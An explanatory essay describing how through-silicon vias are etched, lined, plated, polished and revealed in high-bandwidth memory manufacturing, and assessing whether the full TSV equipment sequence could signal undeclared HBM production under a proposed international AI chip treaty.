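# The full through-silicon via process sequence as a sign of undeclared memory stacking

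## Stacked memory and the claim to be tested

Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by grinding memory chips until each is thinner than a human hair, stacking them, and connecting them through thousands of copper-filled holes. Nearly all advanced AI processors depend on HBM, so a treaty limiting AI chips would need a way to detect undeclared HBM production. The production machinery is an obvious place to look, but each of the machines also has innocent uses in factories that make motion sensors, camera chips and other products, so finding one proves little. It is an open question whether an inspector would learn much more from finding the whole sequence in one place.

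### From wafer to stack

Chipmakers build circuits on wafers, discs of silicon normally 775 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) thick. A factory, or fab, makes many identical circuits side by side on one wafer and then cuts it into rectangles called dies. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the ordinary working memory of computers, stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the circuit has to keep refreshing it. In a server, DRAM chips sit on circuit boards some distance from the processor and exchange data with it over a fairly small number of wires.

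That link is too slow for AI. Patel, Xie and Bennett explain in *Scaling the Memory Wall* (2025) that when a large language model writes text, the processor has to read all the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) from memory for each new word or piece of a word. They list Nvidia's GB200 as having 192 gigabytes of HBM, readable at 8 terabytes per second, so reading the whole memory once takes 24 milliseconds. An older comparison by the South Korean memory maker SK hynix gives 204.8 gigabytes per second for a server processor with eight channels of ordinary DDR4 memory. Reading 192 gigabytes at that rate would take almost a second. Newer server memory is faster, but by far less than the factor of about forty needed to match the GB200's HBM.

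HBM is fast mostly because it transfers data over many wires at once. A stack of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, has more than a thousand wires to the processor beside it. HBM4 has 2,048 data connections and moves about 2 terabytes per second, according to *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), ServeTheHome's report of the company's talk at a chip conference. No circuit board can carry wires that close together, so packaging firms set the processor and memory side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with fine wiring. The memory has to sit right against the processor, and Patel and colleagues point out that other traffic already occupies two of the processor's four edges, so adding capacity means stacking the memory higher.

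Each die in a stack except the top one must pass power and signals to the die above. It does this with through-silicon vias (TSVs), which are vertical electrical connections that run through the silicon. SK hynix's HBM4 part has more than 20,000 TSVs.

The dies also have to be thin, partly because a finished stack should be no taller than the processor beside it. The processor is as thick as a standard wafer, so the current height limit is 775 µm. Hsu (2025), in *Advancements in HBM Process Technology*, a set of slides from the market-research firm TrendForce, calculates that this limit leaves 20 to 25 µm of silicon per die in a stack of 16 memory dies, with gaps of about 5 µm. A fab that starts from a full wafer has to grind away about 97 per cent of its thickness to make dies this thin.

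The other reason for thinning the wafer is that a via can only be so deep for its width, a limit expressed as its aspect ratio. The review *Three-Dimensional Integrated Circuit (3D IC) Key Technology* (Shen and Chen, 2017) lists vias for stacked devices as 20 to 60 µm deep and 2 to 10 µm wide. In a full-thickness wafer, a hole that deep stops far short of the back, and it becomes a *through*-silicon via only when grinding brings the back surface to it. TrendForce notes that over-thinned DRAM performs worse and tolerates shocks less well, so it seems unlikely that anyone making unstacked memory would grind so far.

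The small difference between an ordinary DRAM fab and an HBM fab is what matters most to an inspector. According to Patel and colleagues, converting one to the other mainly means adding tools for forming TSVs, plus more capacity for bumps, the small solder contacts that HBM wafers need on both faces. The TSV tools they list are etchers to cut the vias, deposition and plating tools to fill them, and grinders, temporary bonders (which glue the wafer to a carrier for handling) and a further etch step to expose them from behind. This tooling is the main bottleneck in conversion, and the industry now quotes HBM capacity in terms of TSV capacity. The full TSV module consists of deep etch, oxide liner, barrier and seed layers, copper plating, polishing and backside reveal.

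### Before, between or after

A fab builds a chip from the bottom up, starting with the transistors in the silicon and then adding layers of metal wiring above them. It can make the vias at different points in this sequence, and Shen and Chen give the standard names. In a *via-first* process, the fab makes the vias before the transistors. In a *via-middle* process, it makes them after the transistors but before the upper wiring. In a *via-last* process, it makes them after the wiring, from either face of the wafer, and must keep temperatures low enough to avoid damaging the finished circuits.

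All HBM suppliers use via-middle, according to Hsu. SK hynix describes its own process the same way: it etches the silicon and fills the vias with copper, then adds the metal wiring, then thins the wafer and works on the back.

When the vias are made affects where the equipment is located. A via-last manufacturer can send finished wafers to a packaging company to have the holes cut. Via-middle interrupts fabrication of the memory, so the deep etch and copper fill belong in or near the DRAM fab, unless the owner is willing to ship unfinished wafers back and forth. The backside work comes after the wiring, and the order of steps doesn't require it to be done in the same building.

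### Why a chip treaty would watch memory

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI-safety organisation. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and confine any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors to declared, monitored sites. Such limits hold only if nobody can build up a stock of uncounted chips.

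Article VI of the draft therefore starts monitoring at the fab. It covers the fabrication of HBM and logic chips (the processors), then testing, packaging and assembly. Any production that monitors cannot track must stop. In their notes, Scher and colleagues suggest beginning with these stages and with key inputs such as lithography machines. They admit that a chip's function is hard to judge from the outside, but a large amount of HBM is one feature that helps distinguish AI chips.

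Memory is also convenient to monitor because so few companies make it. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) attributes 97 per cent of HBM wafer production to SK hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron, and estimates that HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives HBM revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026 of 50 per cent for SK hynix, 33 for Samsung and 18 for Micron, which add up to 101. The remaining 3 per cent of wafers matter more to a treaty than their volume suggests, because they show that other firms, including Chinese ones, can enter the business.

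There is a case against relying too heavily on memory. Scher and colleagues themselves measure computing capacity in operations per second and say that HBM and other chip properties matter less. A processor with slower memory still computes, though it is idle much of the time. An inspectorate would therefore want to watch HBM in addition to logic fabs, not as a substitute for them.

Other proposals contain similar measures. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists surveillance to detect new fabs, restrictions on equipment and materials, inspections, and verified shutdown of particular plants. Scher and Thiergart judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that secretly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult" and that international regulations with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt.

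In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how long that confidence can last. They sort the measures in eight proposals by the problem each one addresses: keeping monitored chips from misuse, keeping new chips from going uncounted, and finding chips already hidden. They argue that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to hold for some years. But if dangerous AI comes to need less computing, simpler chips from simpler fabs will suffice, and at some point a hidden fab will become practical. Even then, they think hidden data centres would defeat inspectors sooner, because data centres are smaller than the fabs. To address the fab problem, they propose tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips.

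This argument is sound for a secret factory, but HBM raises a different case. A cheat who already owns a DRAM fab has no building to hide. The fab's location is known, its power and water use are explained, and it needs a set of extra tools. The size and complexity of a fab therefore protect much less against covert conversion than against covert construction. The pool of candidates is also somewhat wider than the HBM industry. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026), a Korean news report of TrendForce figures, gives shares that leave about 13 per cent of third-quarter DRAM revenue to companies other than the big three.

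Tracking equipment would help against conversion, but someone must first decide which equipment to track. The MIRI draft defines AI chip manufacturing equipment as anything used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips. It mentions etch, deposition and advanced-packaging tools, among others, but leaves the complete list to an annex that nobody has written. Member states could transfer listed tools to one another only with the consent of the coalition's Executive Council, but could freely transfer tools for other advanced chips. A deep etcher bought by a sensor company might belong in either category, and a list broad enough to include every such etcher would affect much of the sensor industry.

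### Capability, production and intent

An inspector at a suspect plant may want to know whether it could make HBM, whether it is making HBM, or what its owners intend to do, and each question requires different evidence.

*Capability* means having the equipment and skill to stack memory. A fab with DRAM wafers and a working TSV module has most of it, even if the module has been idle since installation. *Production* means that wafers have gone through the tools and stacks have come out. Evidence about production would include wear on the machines, purchases of plating chemicals, shipping records and the stacks themselves. *Intent* is what people at the company plan to do, and it can change after the equipment arrives. A company may buy a TSV line for permitted products and decide two years later to make HBM on it, and inspecting the machines on arrival could not have revealed that decision.

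The treaty proposals deal with all of these, sometimes in the same sentence. Article VI covers facilities "producing or potentially producing" AI chips and relevant hardware, so it applies to both production and capability. Its seventh paragraph, which concerns only capability, allows the Executive Council to cap annual chip production so that no state builds up the capacity for a rapid "breakout", an attempt to reach superintelligence before others can intervene. Scher and Thiergart likewise want fab inspectors to check that a plant has the capacity it claims and does no unauthorised production.

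Scher and colleagues establish intent by legal presumption instead of evidence. Article II of their draft treaty presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence. The draft has no matching presumption for memory. A treaty could add one, for instance by treating every unregistered TSV line at a DRAM fab as a violation whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then not have to prove motive, which they would probably fail to do.

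A complete TSV module is mainly evidence of capability. It is only indirect evidence of production, because companies seldom leave expensive tools unused, and it is almost no evidence of intent.

### The claim in four premises

A sign is diagnostic if it appears often at the sites an inspector is looking for and rarely at others. Every HBM fab has a cleanroom, but so does every other fab, so finding one doesn't help an inspector tell them apart. How often a sign appears at innocent sites therefore matters as much as how reliably it appears at secret HBM lines. The number of innocent sites also matters, because if they vastly outnumber secret HBM lines, most sites with the sign will be innocent even if few innocent sites have it.

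Combining several signs helps only if each new one rules out sites that the earlier ones did not. If nearly every plant that plates copper into deep vias also owns the tools to expose them from the back, then finding those tools as well adds almost no evidence. The gain from checking the full sequence therefore depends on how often the steps occur together in actual factories, which can't be determined by counting the steps.

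The claim that the full TSV module is a good sign of undeclared HBM production rests on four premises:

1. HBM makers need every step of the module.
2. Few other production lines have every step.
3. The steps stand where an inspector can see them together, on one site or at sites that demonstrably exchange wafers.
4. A violator cannot cheaply divide the sequence or replace part of it.

The premise that every step is needed has the best support so far, because Hsu's slides, SK hynix's process flow and Patel and colleagues' tool list agree. It applies to making a whole stack, not necessarily to each wafer, since the wafers that supply top dies skip the vias. If the premise holds, it can also help clear a plant, because a site that lacks a step and has no partner to supply it is not making HBM in the usual way.

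Other users of TSVs are a more serious worry. Shen and Chen list sensors, mobile phones, camera chips and biological devices as applications, along with memory. Many of the production lines for these non-memory products may lack a step or make much wider holes. Server memory is a harder case. SK hynix describes a DRAM product for server modules of 128 and 256 gigabytes that uses TSVs and stacks two or four dies. It is not HBM, but its makers form TSVs in DRAM dies and stack them just as HBM makers do.

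Whether the steps can be seen together depends on how the industry now divides its work. Hsu reports that HBM makers already tend to leave the bumping of the base die, the logic chip at the bottom of the stack, to outside foundries and packaging companies. The last premise is about what a violator would do once the sign was known. A government that wanted to hide a memory line might accept a division of labour that makes no commercial sense today.

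Replacement is harder to judge, because it depends on processes still in development. The VLSI Symposium (2026), a conference on chip technology, featured a design from the company SAIMEMORY that fuses eight DRAM layers and one logic layer directly together, without solder bumps. The silicon in each DRAM layer is only about 3 µm thick, and some 13,700 "via-in-one" connections per die replace the usual arrangement. These are still TSVs, so a manufacturer would presumably still need to cut holes in silicon and fill them with metal. But the order of the steps, the depth of the holes and the thinning tools could all differ from those of present HBM lines. An inspector using a checklist based on those lines might therefore fail to recognize such a plant.

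## How a copper via is formed in a silicon wafer

A through-silicon via starts as a hole that stops partway down the wafer. The fab lines the hole with insulation and metal, fills it with copper and polishes the top flat. The lower end of the copper stays buried until the fab thins the wafer. *HBM*, a 2024 article by the American equipment maker Applied Materials, counts about 19 steps that HBM adds to the roughly 700 needed for ordinary DRAM. Ten of these are on the front of the wafer, including those for the small metal pillars that later join one die to the next.

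HBM makers use the via-middle order, so the wafer already contains transistors when the vias are formed, and too much heat would damage them. *Process Integration for 2.5D/3D* (Kumar, 2012), a set of slides from Applied Materials, gives 400 °C as the maximum temperature for the front-side steps. The slides also report that logic and memory makers were converging on vias about 5 µm wide and 50 µm deep, an aspect ratio of 10. A via of that size is a convenient worked example.

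### Cutting the hole

The fab first coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, and shines light on it through a patterned mask. A developer then washes the film away wherever a via will go. A five-micrometre via is hundreds of times as wide as the finest lines in modern DRAM, so an old lithography machine can print the pattern. Misalignment is the main defect, since a misplaced hole can cut into a circuit or miss the wiring above it.

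The mask also has to survive a long etch. Hwang and Kalaiselvan used 6 µm of photoresist over a thin hard mask for vias 10 µm wide and 100 µm deep (*Development of TSV electroplating process for via-last technology*). Narrower vias need thinner, higher-resolution resist, which wears away sooner. Hwang, Miao and Rao therefore printed their 1 µm vias in a three-layer resist, then transferred the pattern first to a carbon film and then to an oxide layer that could survive the silicon etch (*Development of Metallization Process for Fine Pitch TSV*).

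A deep reactive-ion etching (DRIE) machine then cuts the silicon. Fluorine from a plasma removes silicon quickly, but it eats sideways as well as down and would leave a wide bowl. The standard remedy is the Bosch process, named after the German company that *Research of Vertical via Based on Silicon, Ceramic and Glass* credits with proposing it. The machine alternates between two gases:

1. Sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆) breaks up in the plasma and releases fluorine. The fluorine combines with silicon to form a gas, which the pumps carry off.
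2. Octafluorocyclobutane (C₄F₈) coats the whole inside of the hole with a film resembling Teflon.
3. When SF₆ returns, an electric field drives ions straight down. They strip the film from the floor but hardly touch the walls, so the fluorine can attack only the floor.

Each cycle lasts seconds. *Process Optimization and Performance Evaluation of TSV Arrays for High Voltage Application* describes cycles that include 1 second of stripping the film and 8 seconds of etching, in silicon more than 400 µm thick. Shallower vias with smoother walls need shorter cycles. If an etcher averages 7 µm a minute and each cycle lasts 4 seconds, the hole deepens by just under half a micrometre per cycle. The example via then takes a little over 100 cycles, or about 7 minutes. The machine etches every via on the wafer at once, so a die with more vias does not need a proportionally longer etch.

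Each burst of fluorine etches slightly into the wall before the next film protects it, which leaves a stack of shallow rings called scallops. Longer bursts cut faster but leave deeper scallops. The machine can also leave a hole narrower at the mouth than below, and Beica, Sharbono and Ritzdorf (2008), in *Copper Electrodeposition for 3D Integration*, found this shape the hardest to fill. A hole that narrows slightly towards the floor is the easiest to fill, because metal arriving from above can reach its walls. Depth must also be even across the wafer, because a via that is too shallow will fail to connect its die to the next one (3D InCites, 2024).

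### Lining the hole

Silicon conducts electricity well enough that a bare copper via would leak current into it, so the fab covers the inside of the hole with a layer of silicon dioxide called the liner. It usually does this with a plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition (PECVD) tool, which uses a plasma to make gases react and leave a solid film on the wafer without extreme heat.

Depositing an even oxide film on the walls is difficult. *Enabling Robust Copper Fill of High Aspect Ratio Through Silicon Vias* (Willey, Srinivas et al., 2010), a paper from the equipment maker Novellus, says that conventional PECVD is poorly suited to deep, narrow holes. Current leaks where the oxide is too thin, and hydroxyl groups left in the oxide can attack the metal that the next machine deposits. Atomic layer deposition, which builds the film one very thin coat at a time, follows the walls more closely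 but has usually been slower. Lam Research, another American equipment maker, sells an atomic layer deposition machine for via liners, as its executive Aaron Fellis explains in the interview *Making sure that AI and High Bandwidth Memory stack up* (Alsop, 2024).

Published liners range in thickness from about 0.25 µm in Kumar's slides to 0.8 µm in Hwang and Kalaiselvan's process, both for vias 10 µm wide. *The impact of sidewall copper grain condition on thermo-mechanical behaviors of TSVs* reports a 0.64 µm oxide grown by heating the silicon itself in an oxidising gas. This method gives an excellent film but normally takes temperatures far above Kumar's 400 °C limit, so it suits a test wafer but not one that already holds memory circuits. Via-last lines that work from the back of the wafer have a lower limit. They must deposit the liner below about 180 °C to protect the adhesive that holds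 the wafer to its carrier.

The oxide blocks current, but copper atoms can drift through it and damage nearby transistors. A barrier layer of tantalum, titanium or one of their nitrides stops them. A copper seed layer covers the barrier, because plating can only start on a surface that conducts well.

A physical vapour deposition (PVD) machine usually applies both metals. It knocks atoms off a metal target in a vacuum, and they fly to the wafer in nearly straight lines. To reach the centre of the example via's floor directly, an atom has to travel within 3 degrees of vertical. Most atoms strike the surface or the upper walls instead. In the 2024 study of copper grains, the vias were 12 µm wide and 110 µm deep. The recipe lists 0.36 µm of barrier metal, but the barrier measured about 0.005 µm at its thinnest.

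Scallops make the coverage worse because each ridge blocks metal from reaching the wall beneath it. Copper can escape through a gap in the barrier, and it will not plate where the seed has a gap. Depositing more metal closes some gaps, but much of the extra lands around the mouth of the via and narrows it. Equipment makers have therefore tried to steer the atoms. Novellus ionised the copper and used magnetic and electric fields to direct more of it onto the walls. In vias 6 µm wide and 60 µm deep, Willey and colleagues got a solid fill with a seed 0.2 µm thick deposited this way, while the seed from a conventional machine had to be 0.6 to 0.8 µm thick. Novellus was selling the machine, so the comparison may be biased in its favour, but the paper includes cross-sections of vias plated with both kinds of seed.

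### Filling from the bottom

A plating machine puts the wafer in a bath of copper sulphate and sulphuric acid and connects it as the negative electrode. Copper ions that reach the seed layer pick up electrons and turn into metal. The machine works at ordinary pressure, and Beica and colleagues kept their bath at 25 °C, so it is simpler than the vacuum tools used in the earlier steps.

In a plain bath, copper grows fastest at the mouth of the hole, where fresh ions arrive most easily and the electric field is strongest. If the mouth closes before the hole is full (called pinch-off), it traps a pocket of liquid. Copper growing from the floor of the example via must rise 50 µm, while copper growing inwards from opposite walls meets after only 2.5 µm. The floor must therefore gain copper at least twenty times as fast as the walls, and the thickness of the liner and seed raises the required ratio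 further.

Three organic additives and a little chloride produce this difference. The suppressor is a large polymer that combines with chloride to form a film over the copper, which blocks growth. The accelerator, a smaller molecule, collects at the bottom of the via and restores growth there. The leveller slows growth at the mouth and on raised spots.

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have shown that a simpler mixture can work. In *Extreme Bottom-up filling of Through-Silicon-Vias by Damascene Processing*, Moffat and Josell filled ring-shaped vias using only chloride and a suppressor, and nearly all the copper grew on the via floor. *Effect of Chloride Concentration on Copper Deposition in Through Silicon Vias*, by Braun, Josell and colleagues, attributes bottom-up growth to the suppressor film breaking down inside recesses while surviving elsewhere. An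 inspector who traces chemical purchases should therefore not assume that every via line uses all three additives.

The electric current must be controlled as carefully as the chemistry. Beica and colleagues plated vias from 3 to 150 µm wide and found that stronger currents made voids more likely, partly because copper ions at the bottom were used up faster than they could be replaced. Short pulses of reversed current improved the fill. Hwang and Kalaiselvan started with a weak current and raised it tenfold in steps.

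A void can also begin before the current is switched on. If the liquid fails to wet the whole via, the dry floor gets no copper. Makers prevent this by spraying the wafer beforehand or adding a wetting agent. The copper seed layer also oxidises in air, and the oxide causes the same fault. This is a practical reason to keep the seed and plating machines close together, but not a decisive one, because a dip in dilute acid removes the oxide.

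All this makes plating slow. It is the slowest and most expensive step in the via process, according to *Through-Silicon via Device Non-Destructive Defect Evaluation Using Ultra-High-Resolution Acoustic Microscopy System*. Wei (2017), in *Examining unique TSV plating challenges*, an article from the chemicals supplier DuPont, gives a plating time of 20 minutes for a 5 by 50 µm via and just under an hour for a 10 by 100 µm via. The additives in the bath gradually break down with use, and underfilled vias are often the first symptom. By Wei's figures, a well-designed bath lasts about 10,000 wafers with the smaller vias or 4,000 with the larger. A plant's purchases of fresh chemicals should therefore give a rough idea of how many wafers it has plated.

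### Heating and polishing

Freshly plated copper has fine grains that coarsen when heated. The fab anneals the copper in a furnace because the grains would otherwise coarsen later, under finished wiring. Impurities from the plating bath can open new voids during annealing. Wei reports that copper with less than 25 parts per million of impurities stays free of voids.

Heat also makes the copper swell. According to Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, copper expands by 17.5 parts per million per degree and silicon by 2.6. Between room temperature and 400 °C, a free copper column 50 µm long would therefore grow 0.28 µm more than the silicon beside it. In a real via, the stiff silicon also squeezes the copper from the sides. Some of the copper can flow out of the top and stay there after cooling, a defect called copper pumping. A protrusion of even a few tenths of a micrometre can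 damage the thin wiring layers above.

Annealing before polishing lets much of this movement happen while the top of the via is still bare, so the polisher can remove the bump. Willey and colleagues also reduced the movement by changing how they plated the copper, but had to adjust the recipe for each via shape. The problem looks manageable with a mature process. Semiconductor Engineering describes a test in which Bhushan and colleagues at Applied Materials put via-middle wafers through 1,000 heating cycles and found no cracks or separated layers. Tungsten and doped polysilicon expand more like silicon, but Beica and colleagues note that both conduct less well than copper.

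Plating leaves copper over the entire wafer as well as in the holes. This excess, called the overburden, would connect all the vias, so a chemical-mechanical polishing (CMP) machine grinds it away with a pad and a reactive slurry. For vias of 10 by 100 µm, Hwang and Kalaiselvan put the overburden at 2 to 3 µm even with a good plating process. The overburden can bend the wafer, which makes it polish unevenly. Stopping too soon leaves copper bridges between vias, while polishing too long can cut through the insulation and expose silicon. An and Zhao (2026) say in the Applied Materials article *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* that packaging work involves thicker films, longer polishing and tighter tolerances than ordinary chipmaking. A DRAM fab already owns copper polishers, but it may need more or different ones.

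A manufacturer might also avoid some of the polishing. Hwang and Kalaiselvan plated 0.2 µm of nickel over the seed and let it sit in air for ten minutes before plating the copper. The copper stuck so poorly to the nickel that they could peel the overburden off with adhesive tape, leaving the vias full. But they had no good way to remove the nickel, since it resisted chemicals and standard copper polishing did not suit it. Others have dissolved the overburden in acid and peroxide. These methods could reduce the polishing that a line needs, but a wafer that is about to receive fine wiring still has to be extremely flat.

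### How one step limits the next

Hwang, Miao and Rao encountered the dependence between machines when they tried to fill vias 1 µm wide and 7 µm deep at Singapore's Institute of Microelectronics. With their usual etch and a thin seed layer, the seed reached only 2.6 µm down, and no copper grew below it. With a thicker seed, some copper reached the floor, but the wall was still bare between 3.5 and 6.8 µm down. An even thicker seed, with a gentler plating current, gave a solid fill in vias 1.5 µm wide but not in the narrower ones. When they thickened the seed further, it sealed the mouths of the 1 µm vias before plating began.

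Hwang and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the etch. The original recipe left an overhang at the mouth of the via and scallops more than 40 nanometres (nm, thousandths of a micrometre) deep. The new recipe left a slight taper and scallops less than 30 nm deep, and copper then plated continuously along the walls. The barrier and seed had narrowed the mouth to about 300 nm, so the floor had to rise by 7 µm before each wall gained 150 nm of copper and closed the mouth. A constant current closed it too early, a fault called pinch-off, but raising the current in steps produced a solid via after 30 minutes of plating, with 0.81 µm of overburden.

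The researchers had to cut vias open with an ion beam to find the faults, because good and bad vias looked alike under an optical microscope and X-rays could not resolve anything so small. So a fab that buys the right machines still needs test wafers, analysis tools and people who can trace a void back to the step that caused it.

Zhang, Smith and colleagues had to improve the etch, the liner, the barrier and seed, and the plating to make vias 3 µm wide and 50 µm deep (*Process Development and Optimization for 3 μm High Aspect Ratio...*, 2015). Vias in HBM are wider than these and easier to fill, but Kumar, Ramaswami and colleagues also describe adjusting the steps jointly for vias 4 to 10 µm wide, which are closer in size to those in HBM (*Robust TSV via-middle and via-reveal process integration accomplished through characterization and management*, 2012).

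A buyer therefore has good reason to choose and tune these machines as a set, but not necessarily to buy them from one company. Applied Materials sells a machine for every step from etch to polish and says it receives more than 50 per cent of spending on HBM packaging equipment. Fellis, in Alsop's interview, says that all the major memory makers use Lam's machines for etching, liners and plating. If both claims are right, the memory makers mix suppliers, and an investigator would have to combine several companies' sales records to see a complete line.

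The dependence is less helpful for telling HBM from other products, because anyone who fills deep, narrow holes with copper has to solve the same problems, whatever circuits the wafer carries. A plant with a deep etcher and a plating machine tuned for such holes almost certainly has the liner and seed machines too, so finding those two is little evidence that the vias are for memory.

### Vias in current HBM

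Via sizes vary widely across published processes. The volumes below are for the bare hole, before the liner fills part of it.

| Process | Width × depth (µm) | Aspect ratio | Volume (µm³) | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | 1 × 7 | 7 | 5.5 | Solid fill in 30 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 50 | 17 | 350 | Less stress and copper pumping near transistors |
| Wei | 5 × 50 | 10 | 980 | Fill in 20 minutes |
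| Willey and colleagues | 6 × 60 | 10 | 1,700 | Solid fill with a 0.2 µm seed |
| Hwang and Kalaiselvan | 10 × 100 | 10 | 7,900 | Solid fill, with overburden peeled off |

HBM vias fall in the middle of this range. In 2024, Applied Materials gave 5 µm as the standard width and expected the next generation to shrink to 3 µm or less. An and Zhao now advertise a plating machine for vias narrower than 3 µm with aspect ratios above 10.

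The depth of a via follows from the thickness of the die. In September 2025, TrendForce put HBM memory dies at roughly 30 to 50 µm thick, and those in 16-high stacks have to be thinner, at 20 to 25 µm. Vias in current products are probably about 3 to 5 µm wide and 25 to 50 µm deep. These figures are estimated from die thickness and equipment makers' statements, not measured on a particular product.

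Equipment makers differ on whether the holes are becoming harder to fill. Applied Materials expects narrower vias to mean higher aspect ratios. CheePing Lee of Lam says in Semiconductor Engineering's *What's Next For Through-Silicon Vias* that HBM vias have become shallower as well as narrower, so the ratio has stayed around 10. Both could be right about different products. A 3 µm via has a ratio of 10 in a 30 µm die, but 17 in a 50 µm die. If dies become thinner in proportion to via width, an older etcher or plating machine may stay usable for longer than the widths alone suggest.

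### From one via to a wafer

The example via has a volume of π × 2.5² × 50, or about 980 cubic micrometres. If copper filled all of it, the metal would weigh about 9 billionths of a gram. A liner 0.25 µm thick would reduce the copper by about a fifth.

Samsung said in February 2020 that each 16-gigabit die of its HBM2E, an earlier generation, had more than 5,600 vias. Patel and colleagues give SK hynix's HBM3 a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre. At that density, a 16-gigabit die would cover 100 square millimetres, and about 640 would fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. The wafer would then have about 3.6 million vias, containing about 3.5 cubic millimetres of copper in total, which weighs about 30 milligrams.

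Even a 1 µm overburden across the whole wafer contains 71 cubic millimetres of copper, twenty times as much as the vias. A plant's copper consumption therefore depends mainly on how many wafers it plates and how thick the overburden is. An inspector could infer very little from it about the number of vias per die, and so little about whether the dies were HBM.

Newer dies have more vias. Hsu links the rise to the number of data connections, which doubled with HBM4. Patel and colleagues say that SK hynix raised its via count almost sixfold in HBM3E, largely to deliver power more evenly. If each die in SK hynix's HBM4 has the 20,000 vias the company lists and measures 12.8 by 11 millimetres, as ServeTheHome reports, a wafer has about 9 million vias.

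The holes occupy little of the die, about 0.1 per cent in the Samsung example, but the vias need space around them, partly because stress from the copper alters the behaviour of nearby transistors. At the spacing of about 40 µm that Patel and colleagues give, 5,600 vias would take up 9 per cent of a 100-square-millimetre die, and 20,000 would take up 23 per cent of the larger HBM4 die. According to SemiAnalysis, Samsung made room for the extra vias in its HBM4 by moving to a manufacturing process with smaller memory cells. A DRAM maker therefore needs a die laid out for vias and cannot simply drill them into an existing memory design. An inspector could look for such a layout in the design files and lithography masks.

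At 7 minutes of etching and 20 minutes of plating per wafer, a plant handling 10,000 wafers a month would need only two etch chambers and five plating cells running around the clock, plus spares for downtime and handling. One machine commonly holds several chambers or cells, so the front-side line could occupy a small part of a DRAM fab.

Even brief use of such a line could matter to a treaty. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, the capacity of five of Samsung's 16-gigabyte stacks. Each stack contains eight memory dies, so one H100 needs 40. If none were lost, the 640 dies on one wafer would supply 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. A single etch chamber could cut the vias for about 200 such wafers in a day, enough for about 3,000 H100s.

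## How the buried vias are exposed from the back of the wafer

After a fab fills and polishes a via 50 µm deep, 725 µm of silicon still lies beneath it. The fab has to remove all of that silicon and a little more, so that the copper ends stick out and can connect to the next die. This takes a second set of machines, and most of these types are also used for routine thinning in factories that have never made a via.

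### Mounting the wafer on a carrier

HBM makers finish the front of the wafer first. In Hsu's process flow, the fab has to add the front-side bumps straight after the wiring, before glue covers the front face.

A silicon wafer 300 mm across and 50 µm thick would curl or snap in ordinary handling machines, so the fab glues the wafer face down to a carrier, a second disc made of glass or silicon, before thinning it. Kumar lists edge trimming as a step before bonding. Wafers have rounded rims, and grinding them from one side leaves a sharp lip that chips easily, so a blade first cuts the rim square.

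The glue can't take much heat, so Kumar keeps the backside steps below 200 °C, half the limit on the front. It also has to surround the bumps without gaps and have an even thickness. The grinder holds the carrier and cuts a surface parallel to it, so where the glue is 2 µm too thick, the wafer sits too high and ends up 2 µm too thin.

### Grinding, and where it stops

A grinder removes most of the silicon with a coarse abrasive wheel, then switches to a fine one that does less damage. *A Dry Etch Approach To Reduce Roughness And Eliminate Visible Grind Marks*, by Mumford, Hopkins and Guy, describes a typical sequence. Grinding thins the wafer from about 750 µm to 57 µm and leaves scratches up to 0.4 µm deep. Polishing removes another 2 µm and gives a mirror finish. The wafer is then 55 µm thick and 10 µm of silicon still covers the vias, so they must be 45 µm deep.

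Grinding stops before it reaches the copper. Continuing until the copper appeared would be quicker, but the wheel would cut through the liner and barrier that separate the copper from the silicon, and smear copper across the bare silicon. A polishing pad would also smear it. Stray copper in the silicon lets charge leak away, which is especially harmful in DRAM.

Some products can tolerate this. Disco, a Japanese grinder maker, told the trade publication 3D InCites (2014) that its machine can grind a passive interposer flat and expose all the vias at once, because an interposer without transistors has little for copper to harm. Researchers have looked for ways to do the same with active chips. *Novel thinning/backside passivation for substrate coupling depression of 3D IC* describes polishing silicon and copper together, which levels out the earlier variation, and then using a wet etch to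 make the vias protrude. The industry association SEMI's 2025 summary of recent conference work includes direct grinding of silicon and copper, combined with cleaning during the process and nickel-boron plating. HBM makers may use neither method, but a missing reveal etcher doesn't prove that a line can't expose vias.

To stop grinding close to the copper without touching it, the fab has to know how much silicon covers the vias. An instrument can measure this from the back of the wafer with infrared light, which passes through silicon. Disco and Lasertec, a maker of measuring instruments, connected such an instrument to a grinder that tilted the wafer table to leave an even layer of silicon over the vias. They tried the system at IBM's plant in Fishkill, New York. According to Disco, an operator without these measurements is making "a calculated guess" and has to stop further from the copper,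 which leaves more silicon for the slower etch to remove.

### Etching until the vias protrude

A plasma etcher usually removes the last of the silicon, and it can be the same kind of machine that cut the vias. Mumford and colleagues used a DRIE module for both smoothing and reveal. They used SF₆ without the gas that protects the walls of a hole, because the whole surface has to recede. The plasma removes silicon about 100 times as fast as oxide, so the vias emerge with their oxide liners intact. If the etch does break through the oxide, the gas reacts with the copper to form a compound that ruins later steps.

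In their sequence, the etch thins the silicon by about 15 µm, from 55 to 40 µm. The 45 µm vias then stick out by 5 µm, which is at the top of the 1 to 5 µm range that Mumford and colleagues give.

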